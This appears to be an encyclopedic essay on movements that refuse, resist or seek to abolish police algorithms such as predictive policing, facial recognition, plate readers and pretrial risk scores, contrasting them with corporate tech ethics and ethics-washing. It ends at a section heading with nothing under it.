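# Refusal, resistance and abolition as alternatives to tech ethics in movements against algorithmic surveillance and policing

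## Police algorithms and the movements that oppose them

Police algorithms are computer programs that inform decisions about where officers patrol, whom they stop or arrest, and whom a court holds before trial. Some just add up points from a table, which a clerk could do by hand. Others use machine learning to compare millions of photographs or vehicle records. Many critics want these programs to be more accurate, less biased and better supervised. Other activists and scholars refuse to build or study them, try to obstruct them, or seek to end them along with the policing they serve. In 2021 the scholar Ben Green listed more radical movements like these as alternatives to "tech ethics", meaning the work that companies, universities and government bodies do in the name of ethics to improve how technology is designed and used.

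### How the tools work

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Place-based versions use past police records, such as calls for service and arrests, and some add the weather or the location of bus stops. PredPol, once the most widely used product of this kind in the United States, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, it marked boxes on a map, each roughly 500 feet across, where property crime seemed most likely. Officers then patrolled the boxes. A December 2024 US Department of Justice report on AI in criminal justice describes a well-known problem with these inputs. Extra patrols lead to more recorded offences, those records go back into the model, and the area's forecast rises even if crime there is no more common than in other neighbourhoods.

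Person-based versions score individuals using their criminal histories and social connections. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the city ran from 2012 to 2019, scored residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of being a "party to violence", without distinguishing likely shooters from likely victims. The R Street Institute reports that by 2016 more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to draw the police department's attention. Police visited and warned some of them, including Robert McDaniel, who had little criminal record.

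Facial recognition starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a frame from a security camera. The software finds the face, converts it into a numerical template and compares that template with those of known people. An investigator gets a list of candidates, usually ranked by similarity. The FBI's system draws on more than 67 million arrest photos, and some commercial services search billions of images scraped from the web. In federal laboratory tests, good algorithms now miss fewer than 1% of true matches, but the Department of Justice notes that the test photos are mostly well lit and taken close up, unlike much security footage. The department advises police to treat a match as a lead that needs corroboration. Police do not always follow this advice. In February 2023 Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after software matched her to footage from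 a petrol station. They held her for eleven hours over a carjacking she knew nothing about, and prosecutors dropped the case a month later.

A licence plate reader is a camera, fixed to a pole or a patrol car, with software that reads the plates of passing vehicles. The system checks each plate against lists of stolen or wanted vehicles, and an officer may stop a car that matches. The readers sometimes misread plates, which can send officers after the wrong car. The system also keeps the records, so police can later search for a plate and trace where the car has been. This second use affects far more people, since nearly all the drivers in the database have done nothing to attract attention. American agencies collect billions of these records a year.

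After an arrest, judges use pretrial risk scores to help decide whether to release someone before trial and on what conditions. One common tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine facts about the person, including age at arrest, past convictions and missed court dates. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that each fact carries points, and the totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for an arrest for a violent crime. A locally written table matches the scores to release conditions, and the judge may depart from it. The second score predicts arrest, which depends on where police look as well as on what people do. *National Landscape*, from the database Mapping Pretrial Injustice, finds pretrial scoring tools in at least one county in almost every state.

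These tools are examples of what Dasha Pruss and sixteen other researchers and activists named "carceral AI". In Inquest's *Carceral AI is here. It’s time to fight back*, Pruss defines the term as "algorithmic, data-driven systems designed to police, incarcerate, and control human beings". The category includes microphones that listen for gunshots, software that interprets mixed DNA samples, and programs that assign prisoners to security levels. The term is also a criticism, because it groups a map of forecast burglaries with a prison classification form on the grounds that both serve confinement, despite their different software, and implies that neither is likely to be benign.

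### The tools in 2026

Few companies still sell predictive policing software as a stand-alone product. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 after a local campaign, and the company's clients became clients of SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector and sells forecasting as part of a wider suite. The R Street Institute, which favours cautious use of prediction, says the technology is now branded as "data fusion" and "real-time intelligence" but still raises the same civil liberties questions.

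Federal agencies are also using new kinds of data to make predictions. In 2025 the Associated Press revealed that the US Border Patrol uses software to search its plate-reader records for driving patterns that the software rates as suspicious, and has the flagged cars pulled over. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays a September 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media into a similar programme that uses financial data. The investigation found that Border Patrol units analysed Americans' financial activity and passed tips to local police, who then stopped drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, calls cases like these, where the software's output becomes the grounds for the stop, "synthetic suspicion".

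Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses ELITE, a tool built by the data company Palantir, to map possible deportation targets and attach a confidence score to each address. An ICE officer who testified about a raid that began with an ELITE lead said he did not know what data the system used to make its recommendations. ICE agents also carry a facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify. According to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, ICE officials said that an officer may disregard a birth certificate if the app identifies someone as a non-citizen, which would give a match far more weight than a lead.

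Police now use generative AI to draft reports. In *AI-Written Police Reports Raise Concerns*, Ferguson (2026) describes how a language model turns the audio transcript from an officer's body camera into a formal report, which could become the basis of a prosecution. The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, the company formerly called TASER International. Axon says it has turned off the model's "creativity", but Eiger, Hansen and colleagues (2026) remain concerned in *Technology Before, During, and After Incarceration*. Officers review and edit the draft, but they start from a narrative the model has already framed, and any error or omission they miss can affect charges and plea bargains. Two states require some form of disclosure for such tools, and California also requires an audit trail.

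Police use AI for more than writing reports. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, describes departments using it to search body-camera footage, jail calls and social media records too extensive for any team of detectives to review. In prisons, a chatbot named Aida interviews new arrivals to help decide their housing and programmes. Eiger and colleagues found 53 technology vendors, whose catalogues listed 122 products, at a single corrections trade show in September 2025. Flock Safety, Palantir and the facial recognition company Clearview AI did not exhibit, so the count excludes some of the most contested companies in the field.

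Staff shortages help explain police demand for AI. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) cites a survey in which about three-quarters of officers said understaffing had delayed their backup in emergencies. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the Justice Department listed 31% more uses of AI than a year earlier. Regulation is more limited and comes mostly from states and cities. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that seeks to override some state AI laws, but the Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* argues that it does not apply to state laws on police use of AI.

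### Who opposes them

Local coalitions organise the people of one city, usually in the neighbourhoods that police watch most. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, founded in 2011, is based in Skid Row, a poor district of downtown Los Angeles with a large homeless population. It holds weekly open meetings, and its stated aim is "abolition of the police state". Residents do much of its research, reading police records that lawyers, journalists or academics would normally handle.

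National campaigns connect local fights over the same product. DeFlock The USA, which publishes *Surveillance Daily* (2026), targets license plate readers, especially those of Flock Safety, a large supplier to American police. The group has local chapters and publishes a camera map and a cancellation tracker.

Civil liberties and legal groups tend to seek rules. In comments to the Justice Department, for example, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2024) called the European Union ahead of the United States in regulating data-driven policing and urged the department to refer to the European rules in its recommendations. Laperruque also wants policymakers to act before AI-generated suspicion becomes normal, arguing that police power is legitimate only when evidence restrains it and that a computer's flag is not evidence. This objection does not imply opposition to policing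 itself.

Scholars are on both sides of the debate. Eiger and colleagues call for more transparency, auditing and research. Pruss grants that reducing bias can sometimes lessen harm, but argues that trying to make carceral AI fair accepts the premise that courts and police should use it. Scholarship and activism also overlap. Shakeer Rahman, who co-wrote the report by Pruss's group, is a member of the Los Angeles coalition.

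These opponents disagree about more than tactics. If a police algorithm were accurate, unbiased, open to inspection and bound by strict rules, a group that seeks rules would consider most of the problem solved. An abolitionist might think the problem had got worse, because a better tool makes policing more effective and harder to challenge. In LSE's profile *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition*, the organiser Hamid Khan rejects the legal route outright: "We've had enough lawsuits." Rahman's reasoning is that if a campaign attacks only one programme, officials can concede the point, drop the programme and return with a sturdier one designed to get around the criticism.

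There is some evidence that police evade local limits on facial recognition. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that police in San Francisco and Austin did so by asking other agencies to run the searches. This should worry anyone who relies on a city ordinance. It is also awkward for abolitionists, because police could evade a complete local ban just as easily by asking a neighbouring department.

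### Four responses to one camera

Four words recur in the more radical writing and need narrower definitions than their ordinary ones. *Refusal* is declining to take part in a system, study or project on the terms offered, often to make another way of acting possible. *Resistance* is acting against a system already in use by evading, exposing, obstructing or contesting it. *Defence* is what a community does to protect itself from data collection and its consequences. *Abolition* is the aim of ending an institution and building what would make it unnecessary. Here it covers both police technology and the policing and imprisonment that the technology serves.

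Suppose a town orders a plate reader for the road outside a block of flats. The landlord refuses to let the vendor mount it on the building, and an engineer at the company refuses to make it work better at night. The town puts the camera on a lamp post instead. Some residents resist by requesting the log of every agency that has searched the camera's records, publishing what they get and challenging the contract at a council meeting. Others defend their neighbours by teaching them to recognise the device and working out another route for a family driving to an immigration hearing. An abolitionist group also wants the camera removed, but the police could then spend the money on a drone, so the group asks the town to put the money into housing or youth work and to rely less on police.

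A fifth answer is to set rules for license plate readers, which would let a town keep using them. The Department of Justice recommends written policies on where to place the cameras and how long to keep records, along with access controls, data-sharing agreements and staff training.

The four words are more useful for describing acts and aims than for classifying people. The landlord may dislike the vendor's terms but have no objection to the police. A detour around the camera could count as resistance or as defence, depending on whether the driver wants to frustrate the system or only to stay out of its records. One group can also do several of these things at once. The Los Angeles coalition shows residents photographs of plate readers so they can spot them on their own streets, obtains police records to expose how surveillance programmes work, and treats both as steps towards abolition.

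## What mainstream tech ethics tries to do, and the case against it

Mainstream tech ethics grew out of a series of scandals in the late 2010s. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a risk score used in American criminal courts wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. In 2018 journalists revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) describes how many people in the industry and in universities blamed such harms on inattention. They thought engineers had no training in ethical reasoning and no principles to work from, so companies and universities set out to supply both.

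### Aims and methods

Many companies began with principles. Green cites a survey of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which 2 were from 2014 and 16 from 2018. The statements tend to cover fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency, in sentences such as "AI systems should treat all people fairly". To apply the principles, companies including Microsoft, Google and the body-camera maker Axon set up ethics teams or advisory boards.

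A fairness measure is a number that compares how a system treats different groups. Among defendants who did not reoffend, ProPublica's reporters calculated what share of each race the score had marked as high risk. Engineers who find a gap between groups can change the training data, the model or the cut-off to narrow it. IBM and Facebook announced software for such checks in 2018.

In an audit, someone, often from outside the company, tests the finished product. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in 2018 with three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released more accurate versions within a year, making this one of the field's clearest successes.

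In tech ethics, universities have concentrated on teaching. One crowdsourced list has more than 300 courses, and a group of foundations spent $3.5 million between 2018 and 2020 to add ethics to undergraduate computing degrees.

These aims are modest but worthwhile. Correcting a faulty score helps a defendant whom it would have kept in jail, even if the wider system doesn't change. The approach has also had more influence than its rivals. In *From access and transparency to refusal*, a study of how governments use algorithms, mainly in public services, James, Hynes and colleagues (2023) conclude that calls for access, inclusion and transparency have shaped policy more than calls for refusal or abolition. However, they think the radical approaches hold more promise because they challenge unequal power directly.

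### Principles without penalties

Green makes four criticisms of mainstream tech ethics. It is vague and toothless, it focuses on individual designers, and companies absorb it into their business logic. It also lets companies engage in ethics-washing, which means using the language of ethics to deflect criticism or avoid regulation without changing their conduct.

Easy agreement on the principles is a sign of how vague they are. A 2019 review found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which converged on the same few values, though none came from Africa or South America. Green argues that this agreement hides the disputes that made people want guidelines. People can all accept that a patrol forecast should be fair, but they may still disagree about whether that means equal error rates, equal numbers of patrols or no forecast at all, and a principle of fairness does not help them choose.

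Enforcement is the bigger weakness. Company ethics boards cannot veto projects, and professional societies have little power to punish members who break their codes. Medicine has similar-sounding codes, but doctors also share a recognised duty to their patients, and programmers have no equivalent duty.

Some guidelines are better than this. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, call the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI "remarkably concrete". Under these guidelines, for example, developers should assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they build it, and people should be able to demand an explanation when a system has a decisive influence on their lives. But a company can ignore all of this without legal consequences. Voluntary principles do give employees and journalists something to quote when a company breaks them, and critics later used them this way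 against Axon, but the company still decides whether to comply.

### Designers and the systems around them

Ethics courses and toolkits are mostly for engineers. Green argues that they steer debate towards how to build a technology better and away from whether to build it, or who should decide. The courses and toolkits also assume that a well-meaning engineer can change a product. But executives can keep engineers from seeing a whole project, and engineers who protest often resign or lose their jobs while the company carries on. Green credits the most notable improvements in technology to collective action by activists, tech workers, journalists and scholars.

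Green concedes that better design can help. No law will specify every setting, so somebody has to decide how long to keep a license plate reader's records, or how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. A careless choice can put an innocent person in jail. The criticism is much stronger for harms that would remain even if the engineers got every setting right.

An invented example shows the difference between the two kinds of harm. Districts A and B each have 100 offences a month, but past police records show 60 in A and 40 in B. The police have 100 patrols to divide between the districts. Suppose each patrol finds one offence and stops five people.

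| How the police share out patrols | Patrols (A / B) | Offences on record (A / B) | Stops (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 300 / 200 |
| All to the top-ranked district | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 500 / 0 |
| In proportion to corrected records | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 250 / 250 |

If patrols follow the records, officers find 60 offences in A and 40 in B. This matches the forecast, so the next month's patrols follow the same split. The error does not grow, but it persists because the police only see what their patrols find. If commanders instead send every patrol to the top-ranked district, the month's records show 100 offences in A and none in B, and the forecast appears even more accurate.

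To correct for this, an analyst divides the offences recorded in each district by the number of patrols that found them. Both districts have a rate of one offence per patrol (60/60 and 40/40), so they look equally risky and get 50 patrols each. Residents of A no longer face 50% more stops than residents of B for the same amount of crime. But the correction only works while both districts have some patrols. Once every patrol goes to A, the analyst can't calculate a rate for B, because it has no patrols and no recorded offences.

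After the correction, the police still send out 100 patrols and make 500 stops, but 50 of the stops have moved from A to B. A stop can still lead to a search, an arrest record or a missed shift at work. The change should please someone who objects to unequal policing but does nothing for someone who thinks 500 stops is far too many. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin made a related point in response to Buolamwini's work on facial analysis when she asked, as James and colleagues quote her, what it means to become "more accurately identifiable, in an unjust set of social relations".

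Police departments don't know how much crime each district actually has, which makes the error hard to spot. Kristian Lum and William Isaac avoided this problem in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016) by simulating drug policing in Oakland, California. Using a national health survey and a synthetic population of the city, they estimated that drug users lived across most of Oakland. Police records put drug crime mainly in a few poorer, largely non-white areas. Lum and Isaac fed those records into an algorithm published by PredPol's developers, and it sent officers back to the same areas. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac then added 20% more recorded crime wherever the simulated patrols went, the algorithm assigned a steadily higher probability to crime being concentrated there.

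The study was a simulation, and PredPol's makers said their product did not forecast drug offences. The product focused on crimes such as burglary, which victims often report whether or not police are nearby, so the feedback should be weaker. The study is good evidence that the loop can occur with a real algorithm and real records, but it does not measure how much PredPol distorted patrols in any city.

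### Ethics as a job inside the company

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, studied what happens when a technology company employs someone to take charge of its ethics. They interviewed 17 people at large companies with offices in California, most of them team leaders with some formal responsibility for ethics, and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. They found that three beliefs kept shaping the work: that the industry's talented people are the best judges of its problems, that technology can solve those problems, and that the market will reward the best solutions.

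These beliefs limit what an "ethics owner", as Metcalf and colleagues call such a person, can propose. Companies judge their staff on revenue, product launches and clicks. One interviewee justified the work by saying that "ethics can save you a lot of money". Another, a research leader, said colleagues would ignore any process that seemed like a roadblock without value. Checklists are easier to introduce because they resemble the rest of an engineer's job, but they can make ethics look like a finished task. Metcalf and colleagues compare this with the 1986 Challenger disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures responsibly but still came to treat repeated warning signs as normal.

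Green gives a more blatant example of business overriding ethics. Google fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the co-leads of its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, which were central to its business. In 2018 Google had pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it dropped both pledges in February 2025.

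Ethics staff can answer that outsiders see only their failures. Metcalf and colleagues accept that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. One of their interviewees turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guide for screening out problematic customers, and outsiders are unlikely to hear about sales refused this way. Seventeen interviews can't establish how often this happens, but they show that ethics owners usually get a hearing by presenting harm as a risk to the company.

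A former social-media executive told Metcalf and colleagues that companies will respond if people stop using a service. The people most likely to suffer from police technology can't apply that pressure, because the customer for a license plate reader or a risk score is a police department or a court.

### Ethics-washing

The charge of ethics-washing is more serious, because it is partly about motive. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made it after serving on the 52-member expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines. Klöver and Fanta count 26 members from companies and their lobbying associations, and only four experts in ethics. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of proposing "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and the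 automated identification of people by their faces. Industry representatives pushed to remove the term "red lines", and the final text instead describes "tensions" for developers to weigh. Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" in slides for a European Parliament event.

Metzinger argues that companies prolong ethical debate to postpone or prevent regulation. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on some of the drafting, agreed in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Green sees a precedent in the 1970s, when biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the scientists presented the remaining questions as technical ones that only biologists could judge.

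Parts of the European case don't fit this explanation. Bergmann came from industry too. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw unless the group cut a section on long-term risks. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, an op-ed excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger also described the guidelines as a compromise to take no pride in, but still the best in the world on their subject.

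In 2020, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. In 2024 the EU adopted a binding law, the AI Act, which bans some kinds of social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. Both rules resemble red lines that the expert group had dropped. They took effect in February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines came out. Ethics did not replace regulation, though it may have delayed it; a law of that size would have been slow anyway.

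Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab under its director, Joichi Ito, and left in August 2019 over Ito's financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame's essay, which Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprint in *Economies of Virtue*, sets out three options for a controversial technology: no legal regulation, mild regulation that requires technical adjustments, and strict regulation that curbs or bans it. Ochigame argues that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" because it helped them get one of the first two options and avoid a ban. In 2019, for example, several cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a law that would require tests for bias.

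Ochigame's most detailed evidence is about pretrial risk scores. In November 2018 the staff of the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded, asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California law that would have ended cash bail and expanded the use of risk scores. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not adopt the scores at all. They objected that the draft treated the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve. The final version added that many experts thought no one should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession", and an easy one, since none of the partnership's big companies sold pretrial scores. Ito complained privately that "they water down stuff we try to say", but the lab remained a member. California's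 voters rejected the law in 2020.

This is one insider's view of one organisation, but Ochigame quotes internal emails, and the human rights group Access Now was similarly disappointed. It resigned from the partnership in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. The essay makes a good case that companies favoured rules they could accept, but it does not show that the research they paid for was wrong. Ochigame accepts that some of it is useful, and that Cynthia Dwork, whose work at Microsoft helped found the study of algorithmic fairness, had honest intentions.

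Some readers thought Ochigame oversimplified by overlooking the scholars and activists in tech ethics who expose harm, though Benjamin replied that many of these people do not describe their work as "ethical AI". *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green and Pham, 2021) includes an article by the legal scholar Elettra Bietti that seeks a middle ground between ethics-washing and "ethics-bashing". Green also wants to judge corporate ethics by its effects and to keep moral philosophy, which critics need to explain what is wrong with a technology. Judging by effects seems right to me as a general test, and three well-known corporate limits let us examine it more closely.

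### Limits that companies set themselves

Axon's ethics board had an early success in 2019, when it concluded in its first report that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras and the company agreed to leave it out. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said that "current face matching technology raises serious ethical concerns". The board had less influence later, and in 2022 nine of its members resigned after Smith announced plans for drones with Tasers in schools.

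In December 2025 Axon began testing facial recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. The test involves up to 50 officers, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*. According to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), the cameras capture people within about four feet and send the images to a cloud service, which compares them with 6,341 people already flagged in the police system. Officers get no alert during the test, and the police and Axon say the system deletes images that don't match.

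Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" in an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board, objected that Axon was proceeding without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police had failed to get approval, and a critic quoted in Biometric Update cited the board's 2019 advice. In April 2026, Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) still described the trial as under way. Citizen Lab researcher Kate Robertson considered the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

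Axon had limited one use of facial recognition, largely because the software was not good enough, and that limit becomes harder to defend as the software improves. Supporters can also point to benefits. R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) opens with an officer looking for a missing 15-year-old at a crowded county fair when a voice points out a possible match. An objection to police scanning passers-by would apply however well the cameras worked, but Axon had not adopted that objection as policy.

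The 2020 moratoria came from larger companies. That June, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition product, Rekognition, for a year, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until Congress passed a law to govern it.

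IBM came closest to rejecting the technology, but in 2023 The Verge reported that it had signed a $69.8 million contract with the British government for a biometrics system that would include facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft cut off only one group of customers, the police. In early 2024 a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that used Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon said this did not show a breach, because the software has many functions besides matching faces. That year Microsoft extended its limit by barring American police departments from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition. These commitments have lasted longer than publicity alone would have required, but they did not end police use of facial recognition, because police could still buy it from specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI.

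Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced more serious consequences for a limit it set. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

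This is a counterexample to the idea that companies only adopt ethics that require no sacrifice, since Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by dropping its conditions. But those conditions only limited two things the military might do with Claude, and the one on surveillance covered only Americans. The appeals court's majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. If that reasoning stands, a company may lose the government as a customer because it keeps enough control over its product to enforce an ethical limit.

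## Refusal by the people watched, by researchers and by engineers

Anthropic could set conditions because it owned something the Pentagon wanted. The idea of refusal comes from people with much less to bargain with, who could withhold only their stories, blood samples or cooperation. Indigenous scholars and other anthropologists developed the idea in arguments about who may study whom, and critics of police technology later adopted it.

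### Where the idea comes from

The anthropologist Audra Simpson did her fieldwork in her own community, the Mohawk reserve of Kahnawake in southern Quebec. For more than a century, Canadian law had stripped Indian status from Indian women who married white men, while granting it to white women who married Indian men. When Canada reversed this in the 1980s, it left each reserve to decide whether to accept the women and their children as members. Kahnawake's elected government drew up a rule based on ancestry, and residents argued bitterly over it. In *On Ethnographic Refusal* (2007), Simpson describes interviewing a man who had always lived there but was not on the membership list. He kept telling her that "no one seems to know" about it. Simpson knew that everyone knew, and took him to mean that they should leave the subject alone. She dropped it and did not explain his situation to her readers.

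Simpson saw the silence as one of many ways in which people at Kahnawake denied outsiders' authority over them, rather than as a gap in the research. Murarka (2021), reviewing Simpson's later book, notes that some Mohawks also refuse to carry Canadian passports, despite the trouble this causes at the border, because they do not want Canada to absorb them. Simpson acknowledges that letting people control what others learn about them can seem to violate shared standards of truth. She defends it by pointing out that colonial governments used outsiders' descriptions of Indigenous people to rule them and take their land.

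In *Theorizing Refusal*, a 2016 introduction to essays by Simpson and others, Carole McGranahan distinguishes refusal from resistance. People who resist oppose a superior, while those who refuse reject the ranking itself and act as equals. Her own example is the Tibetan refugees who have declined citizenship in India and Nepal since 1959 because they still claim Tibet. She adds that refusal can start something new, bind a group and keep alive a hope that looks unrealistic.

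Another of the essays, Elisa Sobo's *Theorizing (Vaccine) Refusal*, concerns well-educated Californian parents who refuse or delay vaccines for their children. These parents have formed a community around a sincere belief, but they may also expose other people's children to measles. An act can have every feature on McGranahan's list and still be a mistake, so opponents of a police algorithm need to argue separately that it does harm.

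Simpson had set limits on her own research. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, in *R-Words*, a book chapter from 2014, asked other social scientists to do the same. Tuck and Yang complain that researchers invite poor and non-white communities to speak mainly about their pain. Tuck calls such work "damage-centered". Researchers who do it hope that proving the harm will lead some outside authority to repair it. Tuck and Yang reply that the repairs rarely come, and that communities are often left with a story in which they are broken. They would rather researchers study what people know and want, or the institutions that cause the damage.

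They also doubt that better consent forms would solve the problem. Members of the Havasupai tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to an Arizona State University researcher for a study of diabetes. She and her students also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's geographic origins, and more than two dozen publications drew on the samples. The tribe won a settlement. But even with honest researchers, one donor's signature would have released information about relatives who never signed. Police DNA databases have the same problem, because one person's sample can lead detectives to a cousin.

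Ruha Benjamin notes that people can hear a request for consent as advice to say yes. In *Informed Refusal*, Benjamin (2016) proposes a counterpart to informed consent, in which researchers explain a project and expect some people to decline. She does not think refusal is always good or that it implies hostility to science. In 2013 she attended a workshop in South Africa for San leaders, some of whom were angry that foreign geneticists had bypassed their councils. Several leaders asked whether the university would train San people to contribute to genomics and question it.

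Ten feminist scholars applied these ideas to data in the Manifest-No, which grew out of a workshop at the University of Michigan in August 2019, according to IRWG's *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (2020). It pairs 32 refusals with 32 commitments. For example, the scholars refuse "racist predictive policing" and commit to examining the inequalities behind the problems it is supposed to solve. They also point out that not everyone can safely refuse, and want "no" to be a real option in every data-driven product. The document is less helpful when its commitments conflict. The scholars also pledge to enter industry and universities to undermine them from inside, so an engineer could cite the document as a reason to resign or to stay.

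Seeta Peña Gangadharan, a communication scholar, argued that some people have good reasons to avoid digital systems or to insist on their own terms. She questioned the assumption that poor people who stay away simply need help to get online. She helped to lead Our Data Bodies, a project that interviewed residents of Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles. Responsible Data's *Technological Refusal When Our Bodies Are at Stake* links the project's work to a wider effort to counter companies whose products constantly collect data.

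Zong and Matias's *Data Refusal From Below* proposes comparing refusals by asking whether a refusal serves one person or a group, whether it responds to past harm or prevents future harm, how much it can change, and whether it can reduce or spread the penalties for those who refuse. The last two questions are especially useful for police technology, where a refusal may bring heavy penalties and change nothing.

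### Opting out, non-use and boycott

Refusal overlaps with the more familiar acts of opting out, non-use and boycotting. Suppose a company sells doorbell cameras and lets police ask its customers for footage. A customer who turns off police requests in the settings is opting out, using an option the company created and can remove. A neighbour who never bought the doorbell because it cost too much is a non-user and may have no objection to it. Residents who stop buying the doorbells until the company ends police requests are boycotting it, and may start buying again if it does. A tenants' association comes closest to refusal if it rejects cameras on its building on any terms and asks tenants to look out for each other instead.

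*Data Leverage* (2020), a paper on how the public can put pressure on technology companies, treats informed refusal as a political form of non-use. It also cites evidence that leaving a service may achieve little. In one study, only a minority of the people who deleted an app tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

People can also refuse some of a technology's terms while still using it. *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025) describes older Korean immigrants who bypass recommendation algorithms, send each other links through the messaging service KakaoTalk and discuss them at senior centres. This is refusal in McGranahan's sense, because they set their own conditions without trying to defeat the platform.

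### People who cannot say no

Drivers cannot opt out of licence plate readers by changing a setting or declining to buy a product. James and colleagues similarly call opting out untenable for New York's free wi-fi kiosks, whose sensors can gather data from nearby devices. They argue that a right to individual privacy is too narrow a response, because the dispute is also about who controls public space. Zong (2025), in *Data Refusal in Conversation with List Projects 31*, asks how people say no without being given permission.

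The driver's options are poor when judged by Zong and Matias's questions. A detour protects one person, leaves past records and the camera in place, and takes extra time every day. Covering the plate is illegal. A landlord who won't have the camera on the building gives up little and protects everyone who passes, unless the police mount it elsewhere. "Evading" may be a more accurate word than "refusing" for what the driver does, because Benjamin observes that people can only refuse what they have been offered, and nobody offered the driver anything.

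Sometimes officials do ask for consent but punish those who refuse. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began a pilot project that used DNA and isotope tests to check where asylum seekers came from. It mainly targeted East Africans. Somalis fleeing persecution could get asylum, and officials suspected that some applicants who said they were Somali were Kenyan. If a caseworker doubted someone's story, the agency asked for samples of saliva, hair and nails. Giving them was officially voluntary, but caseworkers could treat a refusal as a sign of dishonesty if they had other compelling evidence. An applicant who refused therefore faced a higher risk of deportation.

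Refugee advocates and scientists objected on the applicants' behalf. Geneticists said the tests could not establish nationality, since people move and borders divide ethnic groups. Benjamin calls such objections "secondhand refusals" and thinks the project would probably have continued without them. But she presents them as a sign that something has gone wrong. She argues that institutions should let asylum seekers refuse for themselves without a penalty, rather than leave them to depend on a sympathetic professor.

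Chelsea Barabas, a researcher at MIT, turned Benjamin's observation into a strategy in *Refusal in Data Ethics* (2022). She argues that data scientists and engineers can often decline a project because their skills are in demand, while the people in a police database have no such choice. She limits the argument to relatively privileged workers. A software engineer at Google has more influence than someone paid by the hour to enter data for the same product, and can better afford to leave.

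### Refusing inside a research project

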